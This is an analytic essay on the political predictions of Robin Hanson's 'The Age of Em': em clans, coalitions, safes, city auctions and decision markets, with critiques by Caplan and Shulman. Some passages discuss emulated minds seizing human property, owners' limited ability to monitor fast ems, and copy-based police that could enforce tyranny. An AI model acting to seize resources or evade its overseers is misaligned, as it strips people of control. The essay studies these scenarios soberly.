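# Robin Hanson's Age of Em on clans, firms, cities and the future of democracy

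## The em economy and what Hanson predicts about government

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a society whose workers are brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, close enough to the original to think and act as that person would. Most of the book concerns work, money and daily life, but one chapter deals with politics. That chapter is the basis for the popular summary that families of copied minds and large firms would displace democracy.

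Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can either learn how the program works and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the program runs as it is. Hanson told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that ems would come about in the second way. Engineers would need good scans of a brain and good models of its cells, but no theory of how the mind works. Without that theory, they could not redesign an em, but they could copy it, erase it, speed it up, slow it down and make limited tweaks.

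Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies widely accepted results from economics and other fields, topic by topic. When he needs a number, he picks either the most likely one or a simple one. He describes the em world after it has settled, largely leaving aside the transition to it, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. This last assumption matters a good deal for a forecast about government, because Hanson cannot count weak regulation as a finding when he has assumed it.

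### From copying to politics

Hanson's argument begins with wages, which fall because ems are easy to copy. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, while a new em needs only a blank machine and starts with all the memories and skills of the original. Suppose that hardware, energy and cooling for one em cost a dollar an hour, and that employers pay ten dollars an hour for a certain job. Anyone entitled to copy a qualified em can rent a machine, offer a copy at nine dollars and keep the difference. Competitors then offer eight, and the wage falls until adding another copy is no longer profitable. Hanson expects that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks exist, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which is the em equivalent of a subsistence wage. Governments could hold wages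 up by restricting copying, but he thinks that would take strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

Copying also concentrates work among copies of a few people. A firm that can hire a million copies of the best tax lawyer has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a "clan", and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the possible size of a clan at billions or even trillions. Most of these copies are short-lived. At the start of its working day, an em makes "spurs", copies that each do one task, often about an hour long, and then end or retire. An em that makes ten spurs in the morning is eleven people at noon and one at night, which creates difficulties for any institution that counts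 people.

Ems also differ in speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, costs about 1,000 times as much per calendar day as an em at human speed, but it also experiences 1,000 days in that time, so the cost per subjective day is about the same. Hanson takes the kilo-em as the typical worker. He expects managers to run fast and ems to cluster at speeds about a factor of eight apart, with faster groups forming higher-status classes.

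Fast ems need to live close together, because two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if a signal can travel between them and back within their reaction time. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second and a kilo-em in about a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit for kilo-ems. He expects most ems to live in a few dense city-states.

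In Hanson's baseline, the economy doubles every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. The whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar, less than a single four-year term of a human parliament. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would experience that as one or two thousand years.

### What the politics chapter predicts

In his summary of the chapter, Hanson writes that strong central rulers are "more feasible" among ems because leaders can run faster, fill sensitive posts with their own spurs, and use "safes" to reassure wary citizens. A safe is a sealed computation in which spurs examine a secret and output only a yes or no. He says decision markets, in which speculators bet on the outcome of each option, can help advise governments, and combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name prices for whole packages of items, can help allocate resources.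 He adds that clans and cities under competitive pressure "may commit" to letting decision markets steer them, with profit or lasting influence as the goal.

Hanson writes that "one em one vote works badly". Speed-weighted voting, in which an em's vote counts in proportion to how fast it runs, "seems feasible", although it requires "intrusive monitoring". Shifting coalitions of clans "may dominate the politics of em firms and cities", with high costs of lobbying and change, and ems may try many policies to limit them.

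In one sentence, Hanson rejects one voting rule and calls another workable. He expects clans to be powerful, but he treats their coalitions as a problem that ems would want to curb. He describes firms, like cities, as places where clans struggle for control. Hanson's paragraph therefore gives little support to the slogan that clans and firms displace democracy. The slogan has some basis, because a city that commits itself to whatever a betting market indicates will raise profit is not a democracy in the ordinary sense, but Hanson says only that some cities may do this.

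An interviewer who writes as Socrates (2016) reads the book more harshly. In a post also called *The Age of Em*, he describes it as an "efficiency utopia" in which democracy is inefficient and votes and citizenship are for sale. Hanson does mention sales of votes and citizenship, in a list of practices that the em economy "may include", alongside random juries of voters. Listing a practice does not mean he wants it. "I present myself in the book as an expert on facts, not on values," he wrote in an exchange on Econlib (2016), an economics site. The policies he recommends are faster research on cell models, more diversified investment portfolios, and the mixing of em and human institutions, none of which concerns voting. Still, his forecasts are not entirely separate from his preferences. He argues that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, and when he forecasts that competitive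 cities will adopt prediction markets, he is forecasting the success of an institution he has been designing since about 1990.

Socrates reports that Hanson puts the odds of his scenario at 1 in 1,000. Fitch cites the same figure as the chance that the forecast is completely accurate, which is not pessimistic for a book with hundreds of predictions. A hundred independent predictions, each 90 percent likely, would all come true less than once in 30,000 tries. Hanson told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening, and that his qualifies. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 5 percent regardless. He later raised the 5 percent to 80 in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.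 None of these figures is a probability for the politics chapter alone.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016. He granted the technology for the sake of argument but complained that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". Several of his ten points are about wording and others are about substance. His strongest language was for the prediction that the economy would double every month, which he called the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules alone could prevent this, as could shortages of key resources, or any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to do at human speed. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have argued the same way against the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Those precedents show that growth rates can jump,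 but they are weak evidence for the size of the next jump. The politics chapter's predictions could still hold if the economy grew much more slowly, since they rest mainly on the copying and speed of ems.

Caplan also doubted that humans would stay safe as wealthy retirees. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent. This is correct if about a hundred em generations fit into a year. Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

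The objection most relevant to government is about who gets copied. Hanson expects a small number of humans to supply nearly all ems. Caplan asked why buyers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, Hanson's analogies from ordinary human behaviour would mostly fail. When Hanson asked him to score the book against what other social scientists would have produced, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and said that at least 90 percent of the details were wrong if ems were docile slaves. Hanson quotes this answer in *My Questions For Bryan*.

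Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 statements from them and lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four statements that he thought Caplan had misread, that raised only verbal disputes, or on which Caplan was undecided. Caplan accepted 7 of the remaining 19, which makes 63 percent wrong by Hanson's count. Half of the 12 disagreements came from the premise that ems are robot-like, and without it the figure drops to 31 percent. Neither man is a neutral judge, but the recount shows how much of the dispute depends on that premise. Hanson has the better evidence on it. He points out that the most productive people alive are not remotely robot-like, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical labour.

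Hanson's defence is weaker for politics than for economics. To show that docility hardly matters, he listed forecasts that would hold whether or not ems are docile: low wages, fast growth, the length of careers, the size of cities, the use of spurs and cheaper training. The list includes no forecast about government. Docile ems would have no use for votes or coalitions, and Caplan himself concluded in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, that humans remain in charge of politics and business if the new minds are robot-like. Hanson's best answer is a brief comment under the Econlib review. After a reader suggested that humans would control ems from the start, Hanson wrote that control isn't always so easy and asked how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

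### Whether ems come first

Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be "less than halfway" to human-level ability, so employers will want em labour for a substantial period. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he based this on reports from AI researchers that their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total.

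AI has advanced ahead of brain emulation. Language models and the agents built on them already do a wide range of paid mental work, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. There is no agreed scale for measuring "halfway", but an estimate of centuries no longer looks credible.

These systems are also not ems. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it had none.

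By that standard, the field is still at the stage of insects and fish. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains. They also report that the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. No method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons steering a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. The model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). An em with that defect could not finish even a spur's hour of work. Work on the human brain has barely begun. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for a model, and it is still unclear whether the model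 is feasible, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

Cost is also an obstacle, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about one dollar per neuron by 2030. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so one wiring diagram would cost around $86 billion, and the 1,000 scans in Hanson's wage argument around $86 trillion. Even then, the cell models might be missing, because Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring a neuron's function from its structure is an unsolved problem. If cell models are the last technology to arrive, Hanson expects a narrow transition that nobody anticipates, with advantages for the first cities to host ems and the first people to be scanned.

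His later statements still give long timelines. In a summary of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he places the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", and on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution he discussed full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. He has also argued that ems will matter even if they arrive late. In the Overcoming Bias post, he writes that artificial software now benefits from fast-improving hardware, but ems would run on the same hardware and could win back many tasks that humans had lost. Because mental work is so varied, he expects neither kind of mind to dominate all of it, and he thinks his scenario stays relevant even if ems earn only 10 percent of world income.

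That argument depends on AI remaining a collection of specialised tools that improve gradually. The post's example of new software is Windows 10, and the systems of 2026 fit the picture less well, because a single general model now writes, programs and does mathematics. If such systems do most jobs before the first human is scanned, ems would enter an economy whose wages and institutions had already formed around other copyable workers. The wage argument would still apply, since it requires only that workers be cheap to copy, but the forecasts about clans also depend on the workers being copies of a human, with a human's loyalties and rivalries.

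## Clans as political units

Two copies of an em share every memory, skill and plan up to the moment of copying, and differ only in what they have experienced since. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, but not their memories. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Hanson describes a large clan as a planet of perhaps billions of "super-twins", any of whom an em can ask for help. The same em might feel like an expatriate among members of other clans.

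Because copies trust one another, they can coordinate easily, and Hanson expects clans to act as single units in finance, legal liability, wage bargaining and politics. A lender who has seen ten thousand copies of one em repay their loans can better judge whether the next copy will repay. Clans can also buy shares in the firms that employ their members, which gives each side a stake in the other's success.

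Human clans have long practised group liability. In *The Paradox of Modern Individualism*, the legal historian Mark Weiner asks readers to imagine that their cousin passes a bad cheque to someone from another family, and the victim's brother can then put a lien on the reader's home. This rule gives relatives strong reasons to police one another, and lets clans live side by side without much help from a state. Ems could do the same, with far better knowledge of one another.

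A clan, made up of copies of one em, can bargain over wages as a bloc, so it can also vote and lobby as one. Because the copies are perfect substitutes for each other, they gain from bidding together and can hold out for a little more than their running costs, although competition from other clans limits how much. Peter McCluskey asked in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) whether Hanson meant wages 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. Someone who appears to be Hanson guessed in a reply under the review that 10 percent is typical.

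### How a clan governs itself

In a clan, the same personality fills every post. Someone who gives orders well but resents taking them would make a poor clan, because every junior member would resent taking orders. Hanson expects the em world to select for personalities that govern copies of themselves well, since clans that manage themselves badly lose work to clans that do it well. This selection would not remove blind spots, however. If the founder never noticed a certain kind of mistake, the clan's leaders and their critics would all tend to miss it.

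Hanson also expects clans to protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing. Copies are likely to feel like the same person if they make a plan and then split up to carry it out, but like different people if they openly disagree. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell on shared early memories more than on recent opinions. They may also keep copies from meeting in person, because Hanson thinks copies bond better that way, and coach members through a voice in the head that draws on statistics about similar copies. For ems in the largest labour markets, the clan's plan would include even most of life's upsets. Many people would find this much guidance oppressive, even from a government of their own copies.

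Some clans may go further and leave their choices to decision markets. This could appeal to clans that want to avoid quarrels, because members would settle disputes by betting instead of arguing. But Hanson's case for clan unity does not depend on betting markets, and Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, suspects that Hanson's personal tastes shaped what he wrote about them. Baum found that Hanson's pages on auctions and prediction markets said little about ems and seemed mainly to promote these institutions for society today. Copies also make a poor pool of bettors, because markets work by combining what different people know, and copies differ only in what they have learned since they split.

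### Coalitions and nepotism

Hanson expects coalitions between clans to keep shifting, at a high cost, even though each clan is united internally. A simple example, not from the book, shows why. Three equal clans, A, B and C, divide 90 units of city revenue by majority vote, and any clan may propose a new division at any time.

| Current division (A, B, C) | Proposal that defeats it | Clans voting for the proposal |
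|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 0 | 0, 60, 30 | B and C |
| 0, 60, 30 | 50, 0, 40 | A and C |
| 50, 0, 40 | 0, 45, 45 | B and C |

The last proposal is the first division with the clans in different places, so the same kind of offer defeats it too. No division is stable, because at least one clan always receives something, and the other two can use their two votes out of three to take that share and split it, leaving both better off. Even an equal division of 30 each loses to 45, 45 and 0. If each change wastes three units on lobbying and reorganisation, thirty changes use up the equivalent of all 90 units the clans were fighting over.

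Real coalitions often last longer than this, because members lose something by leaving. In *Feudal political economy*, Desierto and Koyama (2024) model medieval elites who could join and leave coalitions, peacefully or by force, without any binding agreement. They derive the conditions under which a realm unites under one ruler or stays fragmented. Em coalitions could become stable in the same way. The cycle would also stop if one clan grew large enough to win votes alone, which would be worse for everyone else. In the book's *Variations* chapter, Hanson expects the top few clans to hold a slowly growing share of jobs and capital.

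Nepotism would be harder to avoid than it is among humans, because an em in a skilled job would often have to judge its own copies. If five clans supplied equal shares of a city's engineers and inspectors, an inspector chosen at random would belong to the engineer's clan one time in five. Hanson considers clan nepotism a bigger problem than family nepotism is today. He expects it to make professional experts less reliable, so ems would depend on them less.

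Hanson discusses remedies only briefly in his chapter summaries, where he writes that ems need "strong policies" against nepotism and may try many against coalitions. Some of the institutions he describes elsewhere would help. Auctions can allocate land and utilities by bids instead of votes, and he credits them with avoiding the lobbying that afflicts centralized organizations. Decision markets would leave a coalition fewer decisions to capture. Police spurs could search private records and report only the violations they find. Ems also want reliable records of their copying history, so a rule against judging one's own clan would be fairly easy to enforce. Getting such rules adopted is harder, because the coalitions they would restrain may already control the city or firm.

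### What human clans suggest

At least three years before the book came out, Hanson argued in *Beware Extended Family*, an Overcoming Bias post quoted by Kling (2013), that the industrial world grew rich largely by weakening extended families. In most farming societies, clans organised production, marriage, politics, war, law and insurance, and people felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. Places where clans weakened early, such as northern Europe, developed bigger and stronger firms, cities and nations. Hanson concludes that strong families tend to be good for their members and bad for the world as a whole.

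Much of Hanson's evidence comes from studies he quotes. One covered 124 changes of management in Canadian family-controlled firms. Share prices fell by 3.2 percent over three days when a relative took over, but did not fall significantly when the successor came from outside the family. Alberto Alesina and Paola Giuliano found that people with strong family ties were happier and reported better health. Family ties one standard deviation stronger were associated with scores 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations higher on three measures of wellbeing. On two of these measures, the association was about as large as that for the highest level of education. Countries with stronger family ties also had lower incomes and weaker institutions. These are correlations, and weak institutions may lead people to rely on their families.

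*The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* (Chen, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) compares how Chinese counties with stronger and weaker clans fared in two crises. It measures clan strength in four ways: recognised ancestral halls, genealogical records, suitability for growing rice, and latitude. During collectivisation in 1955–56, when farmers had to surrender livestock for little compensation, counties with strong clans lost far fewer animals. But in the famine of 1959–61, counties with stronger clans had higher death rates. Chen and colleagues argue that kinship can help members cooperate but can also help elites control them.

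Some of this evidence applies poorly to clans of copies. Human clans often held land together, married cousins and kept their members in one place, none of which ems need to do. Human clans also produced much of what they used. Hanson expects em firms to be larger and better managed than today's, and Reason's review describes work teams that combine members of several clans. An em clan that excels at tax law must work with outsiders every day, so it has a reason to be trustworthy that a self-sufficient farming clan lacked.

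The finding about elites is more likely to transfer to ems. Whoever controls an em clan's money and chooses which members to copy has more power than any village elder, and if the clan discourages open disagreement, its members would hear less about their leaders' mistakes. Weiner argues that only effective government can protect individuals from pressure by their clan: "for clans to become clubs, we require the state." A reply in the same exchange cites James Bennett and Michael Lotus, who credit that protection to nearly 1,500 years of nuclear-family culture among the English and their descendants. Ems would lack that culture, and Hanson usually assumes a lightly regulated economy. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, thinks that clans concerned with status, loyalty and property would be more likely to go to war, and that the book therefore needs an account of the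 state.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that loyalty among copies could go much further than Hanson expects. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start again from the saved state. Shulman thinks this might increase output on short tasks severalfold. Where wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid ordinary emulations for the hardware they need to survive.

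The same method would keep the group loyal. Its leaders could test a saved copy thoroughly, staff a police force with it, and replace each officer with a fresh copy before experience changed its values. The force could have as many officers as there are other residents. Shulman points out that it could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny. He also imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for individuals who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat it like an ordinary day's deletions and rebuild. Rival superorganisms could also police treaties with joint teams of copies from each side, and Shulman thinks this could eventually lead to a single world authority.

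Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain and that organisations have less unity of purpose as they grow, with nations having less than teams or firms. A group that keeps returning to one saved copy also gives up innovation, because copies that have adapted to different tasks cannot merge what they have learned. He thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an em can agree before it is copied that the copy will end when it can no longer support itself. Clans need property rights against other clans anyway, so applying them among their own members takes little extra effort.

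Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that competition must lead to one world-spanning group, though he grants that copies with the same training could coordinate somewhat more easily. The reply is weaker for armies and police forces, where a government may value uniformity more than innovation. His examples of fading loyalty also come from organisms and organisations that could not restore their members to an earlier state.

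Both men's arguments depend on copies accepting being ended. Reason's reviewer doubted that they would and saw "a huge potential source of conflict", although he noted that a spur with an hour to live has little chance to organise a revolt. Shulman cites a survey in which just over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Employers would need only a few people who held the first view, since they could copy them.

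### Whether clans would be free

Caplan doubts that there would be clans at all. In his audit of the book, he wrote that robot-like ems would belong to their human owners' teams, "not their own". On Econlib in July 2016, he argued that neither most people nor the law would see ems as human, and that humans would at first decide whom to copy and under what conditions. An employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they could do, and then demand as much from every other copy on pain of torture. Owners would also choose docile people to copy, so there would be little risk of revolt.

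Hanson's main economic answer is that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em. Suppose an em costs a dollar an hour to run and earns $1.10, in line with the 10 percent guess. An owner who takes everything above running costs gets ten cents an hour, and must pay for guards and monitoring out of that. If slavery makes the em 10 percent less productive, it brings in 99 cents and the owner loses money. The answer is weaker if wages are nearer the top of Hanson's range. An em that earns four dollars an hour would still bring its owner a dollar an hour even if slavery halved its output.

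Low profits also give an existing owner little reason to free anyone, so Hanson needs his second argument, that freedom makes ems more productive. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he reviewed research on the economics of slavery and found that owners relied on pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. In complex jobs, where effort is hard to measure, slaves more often kept some discretion and part of their earnings. He expects most em jobs to be complex. Caplan's earlier Econlib review had offered a counterexample: even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they did not build a bomb in time, and Caplan thought this fear motivated them powerfully. The example shows that terror can work on brilliant people for one urgent project, but it is weak evidence about a whole economy.

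Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in the review were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The share matters less for ems because, as Hanson points out, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job in the economy.

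Caplan's plan also requires owners to know what their ems are doing. McCluskey, commenting under the Econlib post, calculated that if a human checked on ordinary em workers once a day, the workers would experience three or four years between checks. He compared the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners could appoint other ems as overseers, but the overseers would then make most of the decisions. Hanson adds in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so unless someone killed them against their will, the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

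That protects the first generation better than its copies, because laws and attitudes could change later. Hanson acknowledges he cannot rule this out. He expects debt to serve employers better than slavery in typical jobs. An em in debt would owe part of its income to whoever paid for its creation. It could still choose its work and its home, and join its clan in bargaining and politics.

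## Firms and cities run by auctions and decision markets

In the em economy, firms organise the workers that clans supply. Hanson thinks these firms would be larger and better managed than today's, with more narrowly defined jobs and more effort put into coordination. He also thinks competition would eliminate badly run firms faster than it does now. Managers could supervise more people by running faster than their staff. A manager running at eight times her staff's speed has eight working days for each of theirs, so she can check eight times as much work.

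Hanson predicts that these firms will have larger market shares than firms today but charge lower markups. Firms with few rivals can usually charge more, so this prediction depends heavily on the strong competition he assumes.

Firms and clans also need to trust each other. An em whose brain runs on its employer's hardware risks having its mind stolen. An em that learns one firm's distinctive way of working becomes less useful elsewhere, and the firm could exploit this by cutting its pay. In Hanson's scenario, clans protect themselves partly by buying shares in their employers. If a clan owns a fifth of a firm, it gets back 20 cents of every dollar the firm saves on the clan's wages. The other owners still gain 80 cents, so Hanson also relies on clans' reputations. He expects that workers who trust their firm will concentrate on being useful instead of gaming its evaluations.

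### Rulers who can copy themselves

An em ruler could supervise a large government more easily than a ruler today, who has too few hours and cannot be sure that her deputies share her aims. The em could gain hours by running faster, and she could trust her own spurs as deputies, because a spur starts with her aims and ends before experience can change them much.

Safes would help a ruler win over doubters. Suppose she wants to arrest a popular official, but the evidence would expose an informant. She and a sceptical citizen each make a spur, and both spurs enter the safe. The ruler's spur presents the evidence, the citizen's spur judges it, and only a yes or no comes out. In Hanson's words, the ruler can show that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." The citizen has good reason to believe the answer because it comes from a copy of herself.

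The method can fail because the ruler's spur chooses what to show and might show forgeries. Even a one-bit answer can also leak a secret, if the citizen plans beforehand that her spur will answer yes whenever the informant is a woman. Twenty citizens, each using a different well-chosen question, could in principle identify one person among a million.

Fast rulers, loyal spurs and safes would make it easier to govern from the centre, whether the ruler is an elected mayor or a dictator. For land and utilities, however, Hanson prefers a method that gives central rulers much less discretion.

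### How a city auction works

Hanson describes this method in *City By Combo Auction*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that great American cities owe most of their infrastructure to the era of political machines, when one dominant party could coordinate construction across a whole city. Americans dismantled the machines because they disliked unchecked power, and today's zoning boards often protect their own districts at the city's expense. If every district limits density to keep out poorer residents, the city has nowhere to house the workers it needs.

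Hanson asks readers to imagine a new city on empty land, where developers, shops, employers and schools bid for combinations of features. A bid can specify a plot's area, soil and views, and its distance from homes, jobs or parks. It can set limits on neighbours' noise, smell and light, and offer limits the bidder would accept in return. It also states which utilities the bidder needs and at what prices. A computer then searches for the compatible set of bids with the highest total value. The winning bids determine who gets which land for which use, how tall buildings may be, where roads and power plants go, and how much utility capacity each place has.

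In an example that is not Hanson's, three bidders compete for two plots. A offers 10 for both plots together. B offers 6 for one and C offers 5 for the other, but B is noisy and C's bid requires quiet.

| Winning bids | Total value | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes |
| B alone | 6 | Yes |
| C alone | 5 | Yes |
| B and C | 11 | No, because C needs quiet |
| B and C, with soundproofing that costs 0.5 | 10.5 | Yes |

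Without soundproofing, A wins. With it, B and C win by half a unit, an outcome that a zoning ban on noisy businesses would have ruled out. If B bluffs by offering only 5, hoping C's bid will be enough for both to win, their total falls to 9.5 and A wins, even though B and C value the plots more. Hanson suggests adjusting for the underbidding he expects on shared resources.

The city can price utilities using a model of supply costs, or let competing suppliers bid in the same auction. Revenue from the winning bids helps pay for city services. Bidding assistants and repeated rounds would spare participants from stating every preference at once.

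To handle later changes, Hanson would let bidders request an option to keep a similar use at the same price, with a stated compensation if the city revokes it. Suppose B holds such an option at 6, with compensation of 2. If a newcomer offers 9, the city accepts, because it keeps 7 after compensating B, which is more than the 6 B pays. If the newcomer offers only 7, the city would keep 5, so B stays. Futures markets in later winning bids could help the city estimate what it gives up by granting each option.

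Hanson admits that someone could corrupt the system by leaking secret bids or biasing the auction's rules. He still considers it far less corruptible than today's system, and suggests that decision markets could remove further opportunities for corruption.

In the em world, these auctions would replace central zoning and central allocation of utilities. They would not replace elections or other ways of choosing who governs, and somebody would still have to write the rules for how the city spends the revenue and which conditions bidders may impose. Hanson's list of possible conditions includes limits on the demographics of nearby residents. A rich district could therefore buy the exclusion that zoning now gives it, but it would have to outbid anyone who wanted to build homes for poorer people there.

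In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the people who run organisations band together to block reforms that would hold them accountable. If he is right, those with the most power over an auction's rules will resist any that limit them. He despaired of introducing city auctions in "our comfortable and change-averse cities" and thought they might have to wait for a big disruption. A new em city would have no zoning boards to resist auctions, but its founders would write the rules and might resist limits on their own power.

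### Auctions in practice

Sellers have long used combinatorial auctions, though not at the scale of a city. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) describes a 1922 sale of 70 house sites in Alameda, California. Separate bids for the sites totaled $164,243.50. After an appeal, the seller accepted a single bid of $350,000 for all of them.

Governments had raised more than $50 billion by May 2020 from combinatorial auctions of radio spectrum, in which firms can bid on packages of licences. Eight auctions raised $44 billion of that. Revenue does not show whether the licences went to the right firms. An American auction in 1995–96 that did not allow package bids provides better evidence for allowing them. It divided the country into almost 500 licence areas, and the economists Fox and Bajari estimated that four large regional licences would have been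 48 percent more efficient.

In Chile, the government auctions three-year contracts to supply school meals to 2.5 million children. It divides the country into about a hundred areas, and a typical winning package covers three of them. The government credits the auction with saving $40 million a year on spending of about $500 million.

The closest case to Hanson's city is a building in Amsterdam. In May 2011, the housing corporation Stadgenoot divided 7,000 square metres of floor space into 125 lots over seven floors, and prospective tenants bid for combinations of lots. Before the bidding, Stadgenoot reserved a minimum share of the floor area for each type of bidder, so it decided part of the allocation itself. It held one more auction of this kind in June 2011, then stopped because it put up no more buildings of that size.

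Other attempts had disappointing results. Trucking companies took a long time to work out good packages, and shippers rarely accepted them. Chile's electricity supply auctions between 2006 and 2010 led to high prices in cities and poor coverage, apparently because the designers could not balance low cost against wide coverage.

A whole city would be much harder to auction than any of these. Three bids allow eight possible sets of winners, and thirty allow more than a billion. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues note that when bidders can name any package, the time needed to find the best set of winners probably grows exponentially in the worst case. In one laboratory experiment, human bidders bid on only a few of the thousands of packages open to them, and both revenue and efficiency were low. Ems could assign spurs to evaluate more packages, but the computer would then have more bids to compare.

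### Decision markets and the choice of goal

Many of a city's or firm's decisions involve forecasting more than allocating, and Hanson recommends decision markets for these. Suppose a board wants to maximise profit and is considering replacing its chief executive. Traders buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on next year's profit, in two separate markets. Trades in the first count only if the board keeps the executive, and trades in the second count only if it replaces her. If the prices imply a profit of $50 million with her and $54 million without her, the board replaces her, and the exchange cancels all trades in the first market and returns the money.

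Hanson calls a government that works this way a "futarchy". *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025), by the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy, explains that people vote on goals according to their values, while markets estimate which policies would achieve them. The markets cannot choose the goal. If a policy raised a city's profit but drove out half of its residents, whoever chose the measure of success would decide whether the policy had succeeded.

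Some goals, such as good research, have no single obvious measure. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a trial that used decision markets to choose research projects for a programme called MARS. The organisers averaged forecasts of several yes-or-no outcomes instead of relying on one metric. A measure can also become unreliable once enough money depends on it, a principle known as Goodhart's law. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies this principle to betting markets, arguing that high stakes lead people to corrupt the information they are betting on.

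In 2025 Optimism, which runs a family of blockchain networks, compared a decision market with a committee, its Grants Council. Each chose five projects from the same 22 to receive grants, with the goal of increasing the value of users' deposits on the networks over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money. Two projects were on both lists, and the market's picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection.

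The market was much worse at predicting amounts. A commenter on the findings calculated that its picks gained about $31 million, against a forecast of about $239 million. The project it ranked first, with a forecast of $59 million, ended with no deposits that counted. Traders used play money and lost nothing by being wrong, which may explain some of the error. The market also chose the worst performer of all the selected projects, which matters because a decision market that gets the amounts wrong can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly.

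A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that the apparent effect of the grants was no longer statistically significant once analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. Traders can do well by picking projects that are already growing, but those projects may not need the money. The committee was also at a disadvantage. A council member complained in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that the committee had no information on how the projects would use their grants.

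In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a trial with real money. Forecasters bet on how each of four lending services would perform if it received a $100,000 grant. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports $70,000 of trading and a rise of $207 million in the winner's average deposits. The foundation had also committed $250,000 to a separate campaign by the same winner, so nobody can tell how much of the rise resulted from the market's choice.

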